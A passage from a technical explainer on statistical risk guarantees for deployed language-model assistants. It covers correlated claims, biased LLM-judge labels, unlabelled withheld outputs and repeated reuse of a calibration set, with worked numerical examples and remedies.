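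Long answers create the same problem. The theorem by Goren and colleagues assumes that individual claims are exchangeable and sets $n$ to the number of claims. On one benchmark, each calibration set had about 23 answers with about 61 claims each, or about 1,400 claims. A correlation of only 0.1 between claims in the same answer would reduce the effective sample size to about 200, so the stated confidence could be far too high.

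Picking one random turn from each conversation restores the guarantee if the conversations are independent, but reduces $n$ to 50. The operator can use all the labels by treating each conversation as one example, with the share of wrong turns as its loss, and applying a bound for losses between 0 and 1. The bound then limits the error rate averaged over conversations, so a long conversation counts the same as a short one. An operator who has not yet collected labels should spread them over 500 conversations, preferably with different users.

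### Labels that are wrong

Suppose a language model judge labels outputs as harmful or harmless, missing 20% of the harmful ones and raising no false alarms. The measured risk is then 0.8 times the true risk, so a measured risk of 5% means a true risk of $5/0.8 = 6.25\%$. Labelling more outputs with the same judge would make the measured risk more precise but would not remove this bias. To keep the true risk at or below 5%, the operator has to keep the measured risk at or below 4%.

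False alarms raise the measured risk. If the judge also flags 1% of harmless outputs, a measured risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of $(5-1)/(80-1) = 5.06\%$. The false alarms nearly offset the missed harmful outputs here, but not at other thresholds. At a threshold where the true risk is 1%, the measured risk would be about 1.8%.

The operator needs the judge's miss rate on released outputs, which can differ from its overall miss rate. A judge and a risk score built from similar models may overlook the same harms. If the judge misses half of the harmful outputs that pass the threshold, a measured risk of 5% means a true risk of 10%.

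Precision and recall aren't enough to calculate the share of unsupported claims that a fact-checker passes, because that share also depends on what proportion of all claims are supported. Goren and colleagues checked their automated fact-checker against 500 manual labels and report a precision of 0.922 and a recall of 0.905. If these figures refer to claims marked as supported, and half of the claims were actually supported, the checker passed about 8% of the unsupported ones. If 80% were supported, it passed about 31%.

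Error ranges for an LLM judge's ratings can also be misleading. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) built intervals around a model's ratings that were supposed to contain the human rating 90% of the time. They tested four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples, using half the examples for calibration. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one method's intervals contained the human rating only 69–79% of the time. Another method's did so 95–97% of the time, but they were 3 to 4 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5.

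The best remedy is prediction-powered inference, which combines the judge's labels with human labels for a random subset of the same outputs. With a suitable confidence bound, it restores the guarantee if the human labels are correct. A judge's accuracy on another dataset indicates only how large the error might be.

### Outcomes seen only for released outputs

After deployment, an operator may learn whether an answer was wrong only if a user saw it. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 questions, answers the 900 easy and medium ones, and gets 36 of them wrong. It doesn't answer the 100 hard questions, so they have no labels. If the operator drops them from the next calibration set, the error rate for answering every question appears to be 36/900, or 4%. The new threshold therefore releases every draft, and the true risk rises to 7.6%.

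Without assumptions about the withheld drafts, these records are consistent with a risk of answering everything anywhere between 3.6% and 13.6%. More records of the same kind don't narrow this range. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives such ranges for a model's average loss in its worst cases. The method assumes a limit on how far the odds of an outcome can differ between hidden and observed cases with the same features. If the observed error rate is 4% and the odds may differ by a factor of two, the hidden error rate is between 2.0% and 7.7%. The user must choose this factor from outside knowledge, and the result is a guarantee only if the choice is right. The method also requires every kind of case to have some chance of being observed, which fails if the assistant always withholds its drafts for hard questions.

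The remedy is to obtain some of the missing labels. If people check a random 20 of the 100 withheld drafts and find eight wrong, each of the eight counts as five errors, because one in five drafts was checked. The estimated number of errors is then $36 + 8 \times 5 = 76$ per 1,000, or 7.6%. A random sample with known selection chances restores the guarantee, although so few labels would give a wide margin of error. A lender can't get the missing labels by reviewing old applications, because a rejected applicant has no loan to repay. It would have to approve a small random share of the applicants it normally rejects.

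If an operator accepts the assumption about odds, choosing which cases to recover can be more efficient than recovering them at random. Mansouri hid known loan repayments, then recovered about 16% of them, choosing the cases that could most change the result. This removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity at a fixed loss threshold, compared with 16% for random recovery.

### Reusing the calibration set

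Even a representative calibration set becomes misleading if a team uses it for months to compare prompts, scores and models. As with the 20 scoring formulas earlier, every extra candidate raises the chance that a bad one passes. If the team tests 50 prompts on the same 500 questions, all with true risks just above 5% and independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 82%, even though each test has 95% confidence.

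The problem gets worse if developers read the wrong answers and write the next prompt to fix them. The error rate on the 500 questions then falls faster than the error rate on new ones. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of prompts no longer helps, because that correction assumes that the calibration results did not influence the prompts.

The simplest remedy is again to split the data and test only the final choice on unused labels. Saeed and colleagues split their calibration data in half, using one half to fit the risk score and propose thresholds and the other to certify them.

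Even with fresh labels, testing until something passes raises the chance of a false pass. A sequential plan can split $\delta$ among the tests, with half for the first, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds $\delta$ however many tests are run. With 500 fresh questions per test and a 5% limit, the first candidate may make at most 15 errors, the second 14, the third 13 and the fourth 12.

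If fresh labels are too expensive, someone outside the team can run the tests and report only whether each candidate passed. If the team stops at the first pass, it knows only that the previous candidates failed when it proposes another. The candidates are then effectively fixed in advance, so the team can again divide $\delta$ among a planned number of tests. For 50 tests on the same 500 questions, a candidate passes if it makes at most 10 errors.
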